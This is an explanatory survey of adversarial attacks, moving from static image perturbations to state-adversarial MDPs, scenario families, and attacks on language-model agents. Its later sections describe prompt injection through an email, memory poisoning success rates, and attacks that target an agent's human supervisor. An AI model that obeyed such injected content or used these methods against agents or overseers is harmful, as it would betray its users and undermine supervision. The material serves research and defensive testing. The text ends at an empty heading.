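# Adversarial scenarios for agents in streaming environments, and how they differ from static adversarial examples

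## What is an adversarial example, and what is an agent in a streaming environment?

An adversarial scenario for an agent is a test in which an attacker interferes with an automated system while it runs, so that testers can see how much harm the interference does. The idea grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are single inputs, most often pictures, that somebody has altered within set limits so that a fixed model gives a wrong output. Researchers have studied altered pictures for more than a decade. An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions that affect what comes next, such as a robot, a trading program, or a language model that reads web pages and clicks on links. Whether an attack on an agent can be treated as an attack on a picture repeated many times depends on the assumptions behind the picture experiments, some of which are easy to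 miss.

### One altered input

Suppose a neural network that labels photographs of animals correctly labels one "panda". An attacker then adds a faint pattern to the pixels. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the network now labels it as a different animal. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with this case. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

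Let f be the classifier, x the original input, y its correct label and x′ the altered input. A loss function ℓ gives a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label, and d measures how far x′ lies from x. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

*Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) gives the classical attack in this form, with a different letter for the limit. ε is the perturbation limit. In many experiments d is the largest change to any single pixel (the "max norm"), so on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, an ε of 0.01 lets the attacker lighten or darken every pixel by up to 0.01. Other distances add up the changes across the picture, so the attacker may do better by changing a few pixels a lot. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the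 attacker wants a particular one.

Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round. They fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. This measures how close the nearest error lies, which is useful to know about a network but is a slightly odd model of an attacker. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out that a defender can move the threshold slightly to defeat an input that only just crosses the decision boundary, so an attacker who is allowed a larger change will use it. For the same reason, Biggio and Roli recommend in *Wild Patterns* (2017) plotting a classifier's accuracy against a rising ε instead of reporting one minimal perturbation.

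The distance limit is a crude way to keep the altered picture showing the same thing, so that y stays the correct label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel hardly changes it for a person but counts as a large change under the usual distances. They also looked for a real product whose attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. They prefer a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The narrower definition is still the better starting point for a comparison with agents, because most of the experiments used it.

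### The one-step gradient method

How does an attacker find x′? The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one entry per input number, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed using only the signs of those entries:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

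The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input number by the full ε, increasing it where that raises the loss and decreasing it otherwise.

A classifier with four inputs shows how the attack works. Let the weights be w = (1, −2, 3, −2), and let the classifier answer "A" when the weighted sum of the inputs is above zero and "B" when it is below. For the input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), the sum is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the classifier correctly answers A. To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the sum, so they move each input against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.05, the altered input is (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.25), and the new sum is 0.45 − 0.9 + 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the answer changes to B. Each input moved by only 0.05, but the sum fell by 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 2) = 0.4 because all four changes lowered it. Only two of the sixteen ways to move the four inputs up or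 down by 0.05 push the sum below zero, so random noise of this size would usually not change the answer.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. If n inputs have weights of average size m, the sum can shift by ε × m × n, while no single input changes by more than ε. In the example, m is 2, and any ε above 0.025 flips the answer. If the classifier had 784 inputs, as for a small image of a handwritten digit, with the same m and starting sum, an ε of about 0.00013 would be enough to flip it.

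For a linear classifier, this single step is the strongest attack possible under the max-norm limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That ε is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them. Deep networks are not linear, so the method only approximates the strongest attack on them. It still changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave to a photograph, with an ε no bigger than the smallest change in pixel value that an 8-bit image file can store.

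Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear ones. That explanation is less settled than the fact that their method, FGSM, works well on deep networks. It predicts no bends in the network's output along the path from an image to its FGSM version, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found more bends there than along a path in a random direction.

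A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, repeats the step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), each iteration computes the gradient, takes a small step along its signs, and moves back inside the limit if the step went outside. Neither procedure is guaranteed to find the maximum in the formula, so when one fails, a better attack may still exist.

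### What the attacker knows

The gradient depends on the model's weights, and an attacker who has them works in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Biggio and Roli add a grey-box setting for partial knowledge, such as knowing the type of classifier but not its weights or training data. They also caution that a black-box attacker still knows something about the model. For example, anybody who attacks an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

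Black-box attackers lack the target's gradient, but they can attack a substitute model instead. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes the procedure. The attacker generates artificial inputs, queries the target for their labels, trains a substitute network on those labels, and then runs a white-box attack on the substitute. The altered inputs often fool the target too. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported this property, called transfer, in 2013, when they found that altered digits could fool networks with a different design or different training images. Transfer was far from reliable, though. Across pairs of the six digit classifiers they compared, the share of altered digits that the second classifier got wrong ranged from 2% to 87%.

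### What the formula assumes

Gilmer and colleagues inferred a common set of rules from well over fifty papers on defending classifiers. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it within a distance limit, and wins if the classifier misclassifies it. Together, these rules and the formula contain five assumptions.

1. There is one input. Biggio and Roli describe attackers optimising their samples one at a time, each independently of the rest.
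2. The input has a correct label, so everyone agrees on what counts as an error.
3. The model does not change. The defender builds it first, and the attacker then works against the finished version.
4. The attacker can take its time. Mądry and colleagues, in one experiment, restarted their search from 100,000 random points around a single image.
5. The output has no consequence for the next input. If the network calls a panda something else, the next photograph in the test set is the same as it would have been.

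Researchers made these assumptions openly. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the game repeats and whether the players move in real time, and they give spam filtering and malware detection as examples of repeated games. For a picture in a test set, though, all five assumptions are harmless, and they make the problem simple enough to study.

### A heating controller

A controller reads a thermometer once a minute and switches a boiler on or off to keep a room at 20 degrees. The reading is its observation, and switching the boiler on or off is its action. The room's actual temperature, which the controller can't access directly, is part of the state of the environment. A formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), is based on this difference between the state and the observation.

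The policy is the rule that maps an observation to an action. Here it might be "on below 20 degrees, otherwise off", which needs no neural network. A controller that also used the weather, the price of gas and the household's habits might well use a neural network, and an attacker could then compute gradients through it, as with an image classifier.

An episode is one complete run, such as a day of 1,440 readings. After each minute the designer's scoring rule gives a reward, for instance minus the number of degrees the room is off target, with a small deduction if the boiler was burning. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A room that stays half a degree too warm all day has a return of −720 before the boiler deductions. Designers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a reward one hour away counts a little over half as much as an immediate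 one. An attacker who wants to do damage tries to lower the return, which depends on the whole episode rather than any single minute.

An environment is streaming if inputs arrive in order, nobody can go back to an earlier one, and new ones may keep arriving while the agent decides. For example, if the controller takes ninety seconds to process the thermometer's 7:01 reading, the 7:02 reading arrives before it finishes.

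Being an agent and operating in a stream are separate properties, and the heating controller has both. A chess program playing without a clock is an agent because its moves change the position it will face next, but it isn't in a stream because the position stays the same while it computes a move. Mladenovic and colleagues attacked image classifiers that received pictures in a stream, one after another. The attacker must decide immediately whether to use one of a limited number of attacks on the current picture, but the classifier isn't an agent because its answer doesn't affect which picture comes next.

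An attacker on the wire between the thermometer and the controller has 1,440 inputs to work with instead of one, and can spread its changes over as many of them as its attack budget allows. A reading of 19.9 degrees has no correct label, because whether lighting the boiler is a mistake depends on things like whether the sun is about to reach the window. If the controller retunes itself every night from the day's log, forged readings in the log help change the model. The attacker has at most a minute to forge each reading, and can no longer do so once the controller has acted on the true value. A reading forged half a degree low can light the boiler, which makes the room, and therefore the next true reading, warmer than it would have been.

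Of these differences, whether the model changes during use depends most on the design, since many controllers never learn anything after installation. The influence of one action on the next input does not always help the attacker. If the attacker forges one reading and then stops, the true readings that follow lead the controller to switch the boiler off again, and the room drifts back to 20 degrees. A classifier that mislabels a single photograph receives no later readings that could correct the error.

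### From pictures to policies

Biggio and Roli argue that research on adversarial examples began before its usual starting date of 2013 to 2015. That is when the papers by Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues appeared and the subject became popular in computer vision. Dalvi and co-workers had already shown in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter, and the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues grew out of that line of security research.

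In February 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues extended FGSM to policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacking networks that play Atari video games. They kept much of the static setup, because the policies had finished learning and the attacker computed each perturbation from the policy's current input alone. There was no correct label, so they treated the action that the policy rated highest as correct, which is reasonable only if the policy plays well. By May, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) had varied how often the attacker interferes during a game of Pong, a choice that does not arise when attacking a single picture.

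## What changes when the attacked system acts in a loop?

The first attacks on game-playing policies treated each video frame as a separate picture. They ignored where a wrong action leads, which is what matters most to an attacker who wants to lower the return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) included these consequences in the attacker's problem, using a model called the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

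### False observations, true states

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probability p(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward R(s, a, s′) for that move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The SA-MDP adds an attacker and, for each true state s, a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent. B(s) limits how the attacker can change observations, as ε limits changes to pictures.

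At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and picks an observation o from B(s). The agent sees only o and draws its action from π(a|o), its policy's distribution over actions given o. The environment then transitions from s. In the heating example, a forged reading of 19.8 degrees makes the agent turn on the boiler, but the room warms from its true temperature of 20.2 degrees.

The attacker can do this at every step of the episode. The model has a perturbation limit but no attack budget.

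### The strongest attack on a fixed policy

Suppose the agent has finished learning and its policy stays as it is. Let V(s) be the return the agent can expect from state s if the attacker plays as well as possible. Zhang and colleagues show that V satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|o) · Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

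The bracket holds the reward for the current move plus the discounted value of the next state. That value is also V, so it accounts for the attack continuing from there. The sum over s′ averages the bracket over the possible next states, with probabilities that depend on the true state s. The sum over a averages over the agent's possible actions, with probabilities that depend on the false observation o. The attacker chooses the o that makes the result smallest.

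The attacker controls only the observation o, which affects only the policy π's choice of action. The attacker can therefore cause harm only by changing what the agent does, and has no influence in state s if the policy acts the same way on every observation in B(s).

Static attacks have no γ V(s′) term. When γ = 0, the term disappears and the attacker faces a separate problem at each step, much like the picture formula with lost reward in place of the classifier's loss. When γ is near 1, the attacker can sometimes do more damage overall by letting the agent collect a good reward now and steering it into a worse state.

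One can solve the equation by guessing a value for every V(s), computing the right-hand side, putting the results back in and repeating. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the procedure always converges. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 falls below 1 after about 460 sweeps. The method works because the fixed policy and the environment together form an ordinary MDP for the attacker. The attacker's actions are the observations it may show the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A strongest attacker therefore exists, and it needs no randomness. The procedure is guaranteed to find it only where a computer can go through all the states, while gradient attacks on images have no such guarantee. For a robot or a video game, researchers approximate the strongest attacker, for instance by training one.

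### Three states and two actions

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect on a good policy with an environment small enough to solve by hand. It has three states, S1, S2 and S3. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, or from S3 back to S1. Moving out of S1 earns a reward of 1, and so does staying in S2 or staying in S3. Everything else earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show any of the three states at any time. (The paper's printed list of moves contains slips for S2 and S3. The version here fits its stated rewards and values.)

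Without an attacker, the best policy moves out of S1 and then stays wherever it is. It earns 1 at every step, which gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker can reduce the return to 0 by making the agent choose the wrong action every time. When the true state is S1, the attacker shows S2, so the agent stays. When the true state is S2 or S3, the attacker shows S1, so the agent moves.

An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step picks the rewarded action half the time, whatever the attacker shows it, so its return is 50.

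| Policy | Return from S1 | Return from S2 | Return from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from S1, stay in S2 and S3, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, under attack | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

Eight policies here are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action on the same observation. Six of them stay for some observations and move for others, and the attacker reduces each of these to 0 by showing whichever state triggers the wrong action. Neither of the other two, "always stay" and "always move", matches the coin from all three states. This can't happen in an ordinary MDP, where for any random policy there is a deterministic one at least as good from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that under attack there can be a random policy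 that no deterministic policy matches from every state.

All the policies that still earn something under attack ignore what they observe. The coin toss is one of them, but it gives up half the return even when nobody attacks. An agent that stays nine times out of ten, whatever it sees, does better, earning more than 60 from every state (own calculation). Random policies also have a practical drawback. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a rule which picks a patient's treatment partly by chance would be hard to explain to the people who must apply it.

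A further theorem is that an environment under attack may have no policy that is best from every starting state, at least among policies that look only at the current observation. Ordinary MDPs do have such a policy. In the three-state environment, it would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, as "always stay" does. Because the attacker can show S1 when the true state is S2 or S3, the policy could earn this only by staying on every observation. But then it would earn 0 from S1, where the coin toss earns 50. A designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter more.

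### How much return can the attacker take?

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage:

largest loss of return in any state ≤ α · D, where α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward).

D measures how far the attacker can shift the policy's action probabilities. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities, for the true state and allowed false observation that make this sum largest. D is 0 if the probabilities never change and 1 if, in some state, the attacker can make the policy switch from always choosing one action to always choosing another. "Largest reward" means the largest absolute value, so a penalty of −5 counts as 5.

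The figures in this paragraph are my own calculations. With γ = 0.99, the term γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 19,802 times the largest reward. The return always lies between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so an attacker can reduce it by at most 200 times that reward. The theorem gives a tighter limit only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 1%. If rewards are never negative, the largest possible loss is 100 times the largest reward, and D must be below about 0.5%. In the three-state environment, the theorem correctly gives a loss of zero for the coin toss. For the policy that was best without an attacker, it gives a limit of 19,802, while the true loss is 100.

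α is large partly because a small change in the action probabilities at each step can greatly reduce the return over many steps. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a fatal mistake, after which it earns nothing. If the attacker raises the chance of that mistake from zero to 1% per step, the return falls from 100 to about 50. The theorem's bound on the loss is 198, about four times too high. The theorem's main use so far has been to motivate a training method that penalises changes in the action probabilities.

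### How errors compound

A classifier that mislabels 1% of its images is still 99% accurate, but the same error rate can make an agent fail most of its episodes. Suppose a task needs 100 correct steps in a row, and an attack causes an error at each step with an independent probability of 1%. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attack makes about 63% of episodes fail.

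The independence assumption is an idealisation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, reports that measured success is higher than the formula predicts in some cases and lower in others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the formula on 23,392 episodes with ten models and no attacker. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula predicts 33%. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas applying the formula to the average would give about 34% (own arithmetic). Averaging strong and weak models together accounts for part of that gap.

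Success can fall faster than the formula predicts when one error makes the next more likely, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. In a manual reading of failed runs, the paper found something similar in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in text form). It cautions that whether a single step in such tasks was correct is partly a matter of judgement.

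The harm an error does depends largely on whether the task lets the agent recover. If each error sends the agent off course for ten steps and it then recovers, a 1% chance of error at each step on course means it spends about 9% of its time off course. Without recovery, it would fail 63% of its episodes. In the three-state environment, an attacker who forges a single observation while the agent is in S2 makes it move to S3 and miss one reward. The agent then stays in S3 and earns rewards as before, so the return drops from 100 to 99. In the earlier attack, the return fell to 0 only because the attacker forged every observation.

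Even when a task allows recovery, the agent has to notice that something is wrong. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark that places agents in a persistent survival game, found that most of them eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error. They did worse at long procedures when no error message prompted them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run, and no response in any run removed its effects. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, and a language model did the annotation. Still, these results suggest that a false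 observation does more damage if it triggers no error message.

### Changed actions and ordinary-looking inputs

An attack on an image classifier does its damage by changing the label, but changing an agent's action may do no damage, because two actions can lead to the same result or because the original action wasn't very good. An attacker who only tries to change the action as much as possible can therefore miss more harmful changes.

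*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks on four simulated walking robots. On the four-legged one, called Ant, an ordinary policy had an average return of 5,687 without an attacker. An attack that maximised the change in action reduced the return to 1,759. An attacker trained to lower the return, under the same perturbation limit, reduced it to −872, and some of the robots it attacked walked backwards. The trained attacker also did more harm on the other three robots.

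Some attacks did no harm. A second Ant policy, trained for robustness, earned a return of 4,292 without an attacker, 4,662 under the attack that maximised the change in action, and 4,986 under random noise. Returns varied by several hundred points between episodes, so these differences don't show that the attacks helped. Judged by the number of changed actions, however, the attacks would have counted as successful.

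The same paper contains a small example on a grid, where an agent must reach a target and avoid traps. The policy is a table of the best action for each cell, without a neural network. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell instead of the agent's true one. Each reported cell is real and would not look odd on its own, but the attacker can still lead the agent into a trap repeatedly.

Explanations of adversarial images usually start from a property of neural networks, such as their near-linearity. A policy stored as a table has no such property. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between a network that misreads its input and a policy that acts unwisely when its input may be false. Making a network less sensitive addresses the first problem more directly than the second.

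The heating controller can go wrong in the same way. If the attacker makes every reading half a degree too low, the controller holds the room at about 20.5 degrees all day. Each reading would look normal for a thermometer accurate to half a degree. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out, but the forged errors are all in the same direction.

### Attackers and agents with memory

The attacker in the SA-MDP has no memory, and its rule for choosing observations never changes. Zhang and colleagues assumed this in 2020 because the attacks then in use computed each alteration from the current input and a frozen network, and they left other attackers to later work. The assumption is narrow because an attacker with a budget must at least remember how much of it is left, and an attacker who builds up a deception over many steps must remember what it has shown the agent so far.

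Assuming that the attacker has no memory does not weaken the attack if the agent's policy is fixed and also memoryless, and the attacker has no budget limiting its attacks. The attacker then faces an ordinary MDP, where the best rule needs only the current state. The objection matters once the agent has memory, which can help it withstand an attack. Zhang and colleagues (2021) show that when the attacker's rule is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which observations give uncertain information about the state, so past observations and actions are useful clues. On the grid, they computed a policy with eight internal memory states that almost cancelled the effect of the attack.

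But that attacker could not respond to the new policy. Good policies of this kind are also hard to compute. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding the best memoryless defence against altered observations is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Giving a network some memory and training it as usual is not enough either. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the lowest return under attack was −886 for a network with memory and −660 for one without.

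*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) lets both the agent and the attacker remember everything they have seen. It proves that even with memory, no policy in the three-state environment is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S3 and something from S1. Suppose the agent starts in S1 and the attacker always shows it the true state. To earn anything, the agent must at some point move after seeing S1 some number of times in a row. Now suppose it starts in S3 and the attacker shows it S1 the same number of times. The agent has the same history, so it may move at the same point and lose a reward, which brings its return from S3 below 100.

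The forged history is identical to an honest one, so no detector that sees only what the agent sees could tell them apart. Such a history is the extreme case of a harmful sequence that looks ordinary.

Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the starting states are fixed, there is a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone), and they give a method for approximating it. Giving both sides memory can help either one. In a two-step game they designed, the agent earned 0.25 when neither side had memory and 0 when both did, because the attacker could adapt its lies to the agent's first move. In a short version of the Atari game Freeway, the agent earned 0.857 without an attacker, about 0.759 when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did.

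With Freeway's default settings, the agent found a fixed sequence of moves that worked regardless of what the screen showed, so false observations could not affect it. The attack had an effect only when the game was modified to start from one of two similar screens, chosen at random. The method is also slow. In randomly generated games, every two extra steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30. The theory now covers attackers with memory, but exact answers are available only for short games or ones with few distinct histories.

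### Altered observations and altered dynamics

An attacker could also leave the thermometer alone and open a window. The controller would then read the true temperature, but the room would respond differently to the boiler. The formal model for this is the robust MDP. It replaces the known probabilities p(s′|s, a) with a set of possible ones, and the agent must do well under the worst of them. In its simplest form, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy is

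V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · min over q in P(s, a) of Σₛ′ q(s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

where P(s, a) is the set of allowed probabilities for the next state. The policy now acts on the true state s, and the minimum has moved to the transitions. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) treats the attacker here as a player who chooses the next-state probabilities, either by a fixed rule or in response to the whole history.

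The difference greatly affects what one can compute. Grand-Clément explains that if the worst case can be chosen separately for each state, a robust MDP has policies that are best from every starting state, and adapted versions of the standard algorithms find them efficiently. The agent knows which state it is in, so it can prepare for the worst there without giving anything up in other states. In the SA-MDP, the same observation may come from several true states, so the agent must choose one response for all of them. That is why "always stay" did so well from S2 and so badly from S1.

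The two models also suit different tests. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues recommended robust MDPs for changes in physical quantities, such as a robot's mass or the length of its limbs. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on both observations and dynamics in one framework, but treats robustness to each separately. The literature uses "robust reinforcement learning" for both, although a controller that copes with an open window may still fail when the thermometer readings are false. Anyone who claims an agent is robust therefore needs to specify whether the observations or the dynamics were altered.

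## How are adversarial scenarios sorted into families?

Testers group their tests into scenario families, which are sets of test episodes that share one kind of disturbance and differ in settings such as size, timing or target. "False thermometer readings" is too broad for a family because it covers both a thermometer that reads half a degree low all day and an attacker who forges a single reading at 7:01, and a controller may cope with one but not the other. "The thermometer reads too low by a constant amount" is specific enough. A tester can vary the amount, starting time and duration to find the point at which the controller begins to fail.

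### From a description to a test case

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) provides a useful vocabulary for this by distinguishing three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as a car following a truck through a motorway curve. A logical scenario turns the words into quantities, such as lane width, curve radius and the positions of the two vehicles, and gives each one a range. It can also include conditions (the truck must be ahead of the car) and the probability of each value in real traffic. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every quantity.

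A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers have to choose which to run. They can test one value from each group of similar values, or the ends of each range. Menzel and colleagues point out that such methods generate tests systematically but don't show how many tests are enough.

A concrete scenario also needs a definition of success. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for automated vehicles, in defining a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria. For the heating controller, the criterion might be that the room stays within one degree of 20.

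In this vocabulary, a scenario family is a logical scenario. Static adversarial examples fit too, because "change each pixel by at most ε" is a logical scenario with one range per pixel, and each altered picture is a concrete one. Probabilities are harder to apply to attacks. We can ask how often a worn thermometer reads half a degree low, but an attacker will choose the most harmful value however rare it is in nature, so the ends of the ranges matter more than the probabilities inside them.

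Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, found an ambiguity in the term "concrete scenario" that matters for agents. It can mean either a starting situation with fixed settings, from which the run develops, or the complete sequence of events. Suppose a tester plays yesterday's thermometer log to a new controller. The next reading will be the same whether or not the controller lights the boiler. Its actions no longer affect later inputs, so it is in the same position as a classifier receiving a stream of pictures. A rule such as "subtract half a degree from the true reading" avoids this, because the true reading still depends on the boiler.

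Neurohr and colleagues also describe abstract scenarios, which state conditions in a formal logic that a run must meet. An example is "At some point the controller reads less than 20 degrees while the room is warmer." A biased thermometer, a delayed signal and a forged reading can all meet that condition, so an abstract scenario can group attacks by effect, whereas a logical scenario would separate them by method.

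### What separates one family from another

The most common way to sort adversarial scenarios is by what the attacker alters, which may be an observation, a reward, an action, the dynamics of the environment, a message, the agent's stored memory or the behaviour of another participant. Two of these can look identical to the agent. For example, an attacker can forge a high temperature reading on the wire from a thermometer to a controller, or warm the thermometer by hand, and the controller receives the same number. The distinction still matters for defence because encrypting the wire stops only the forgery.

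Families also differ in when the attacker acts, which may be before the agent goes into use, at every step, or at a few chosen moments. Some attacks have two stages. In memory poisoning, the agent stores a malicious entry, which later affects what the agent does. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) measured these stages separately in language-model agents, which shows where the attack failed in a way that a single success rate would not. On average, the agents stored the entry in 98% of attempts, but it took effect in only about 60%.

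An attack is easier to notice when the observer can compare the altered item with others. A person looking at an altered photograph usually has only that photograph. In a stream, an observer can compare each reading with those before and after it, so a forged reading of 15 degrees between two readings of 20 stands out even though 15 is a normal temperature. A constant error of half a degree causes no such jump between readings after its first minute.

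The attacker's knowledge matters, as it does for images, but for agents it also includes whether the attacker knows the true state of the environment. Attackers also differ in their goals. One may try to lower the agent's return by any means, while another may try to cause a particular event, such as a crash or a payment.

Testers can keep the number of families manageable by separating only disturbances that work differently and treating differences of degree as settings. Making a new family for every combination of answers would soon produce hundreds.

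### Two surveys of attacks on reinforcement learning

Schott and colleagues first divide attacks by whether they alter observations or dynamics. They count an altered action as a change in dynamics, since the agent's chosen action no longer has its usual effect. The attacker can also change the transition itself, or the state just before or just after it. Schott and colleagues illustrate this difference in timing with a car changing lanes. If the attacker moves the surrounding vehicles after the car has decided but before it steers, the car acts on outdated information about the road. If the attacker moves them after the lane change, the car can see their new positions before it decides again.

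Scenarios can also be sorted by the attacker's objective, which may be to change the agent's immediate decision as much as possible or to affect the total reward over many steps. Either kind of attack can be targeted, meaning that it aims for a chosen action or a chosen outcome, such as a crash.

Schott and colleagues then divide attacks by how they are computed. Direct optimisation solves a new problem for every input, while an adversarial policy is an attacker trained in advance. The difference matters little for pictures, where the attacker has time, but in a stream, slow computation can make an attack impossible. By their estimates, the one-step gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas AutoAttack, a combination of attacks for careful evaluation, needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes. An adversarial policy takes a lot of computation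 to train but little to run during the episode.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into four classes, according to whether they target the state space, the reward function, the action space or the model. It also records whether an attack happens during training or during use. The two surveys classify the same attacks on a heating controller differently.

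| Attack | Schott and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forge a thermometer reading | Observation | State space, through observations |
| Open a window | Dynamics | State space, through the environment |
| Reverse the command to the boiler | Dynamics | Action space |
| Falsify rewards during training | Out of scope | Reward function |
| Change the network's weights | No class | Model |

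The disagreement about rewards matters when an agent keeps learning after deployment. Schott and colleagues leave rewards out because an agent uses them only in training, so altering them does not affect its robustness in use. That holds for a policy that has finished learning, but if a controller retunes itself every night from logged rewards, an attacker can still influence it by altering them. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that reduced agents to nearly random play by delaying or withholding rewards while they learned Atari games. Another version made the agents take the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the states it targeted.

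The 2025 scheme is broader, but its boundaries are less clear. It lists changing the reward function both as a way to manipulate the environment and as a separate class. Wu and colleagues define attacks on the model as changes to its structure or weights, yet the three studies they discuss in that class involve copying a policy by querying or watching it, which leaves the original unchanged. The classes are also very unequal in size, with 14 of the 24 papers in their summary table involving the state space. The division between observations and dynamics is more useful for deciding which test to build, because the two require different formal models and defences.

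### What the surveys leave out for language-model agents

Suppose an agent that manages a mailbox receives an email containing an attacker's instructions. In both surveys this would count as an altered observation, but a perturbation limit on it would mean little. The email may be entirely new, and it does harm because the agent treats its content as a request.

*Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Google DeepMind researchers sort attacks on language-model agents by target: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory, its actions, systems of several agents, and the human who supervises the agent. An attack on the supervisor might exploit people's tendency to trust a machine's output. The researchers consider this class largely unexplored, and neither reinforcement-learning survey has a category for it, since their formal models contain no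 supervisor.

Sorting attacks by target becomes ambiguous when one attack passes through several targets. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, give the example of hostile text that arrives through a tool, distorts the agent's reasoning, stays in memory and later leads to an unauthorised action. One tester could file this under tools and another under memory. Baek and colleagues therefore label each attack by the parts of the system it affects, the boundaries it crosses, the security properties it violates and the types of agent researchers have tried it on.

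Baek and colleagues' labels make an attack's path easier to see but do not record the order of its steps. Two attacks with the same labels can therefore unfold differently, and that difference matters in a stream. Baek and colleagues also examined 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or attack material. Most dealt with prompts, memory or tools in single agents, and fewer with attacks that persist or develop over many steps. They caution that this describes their selection, not the whole field.

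### SentryBench

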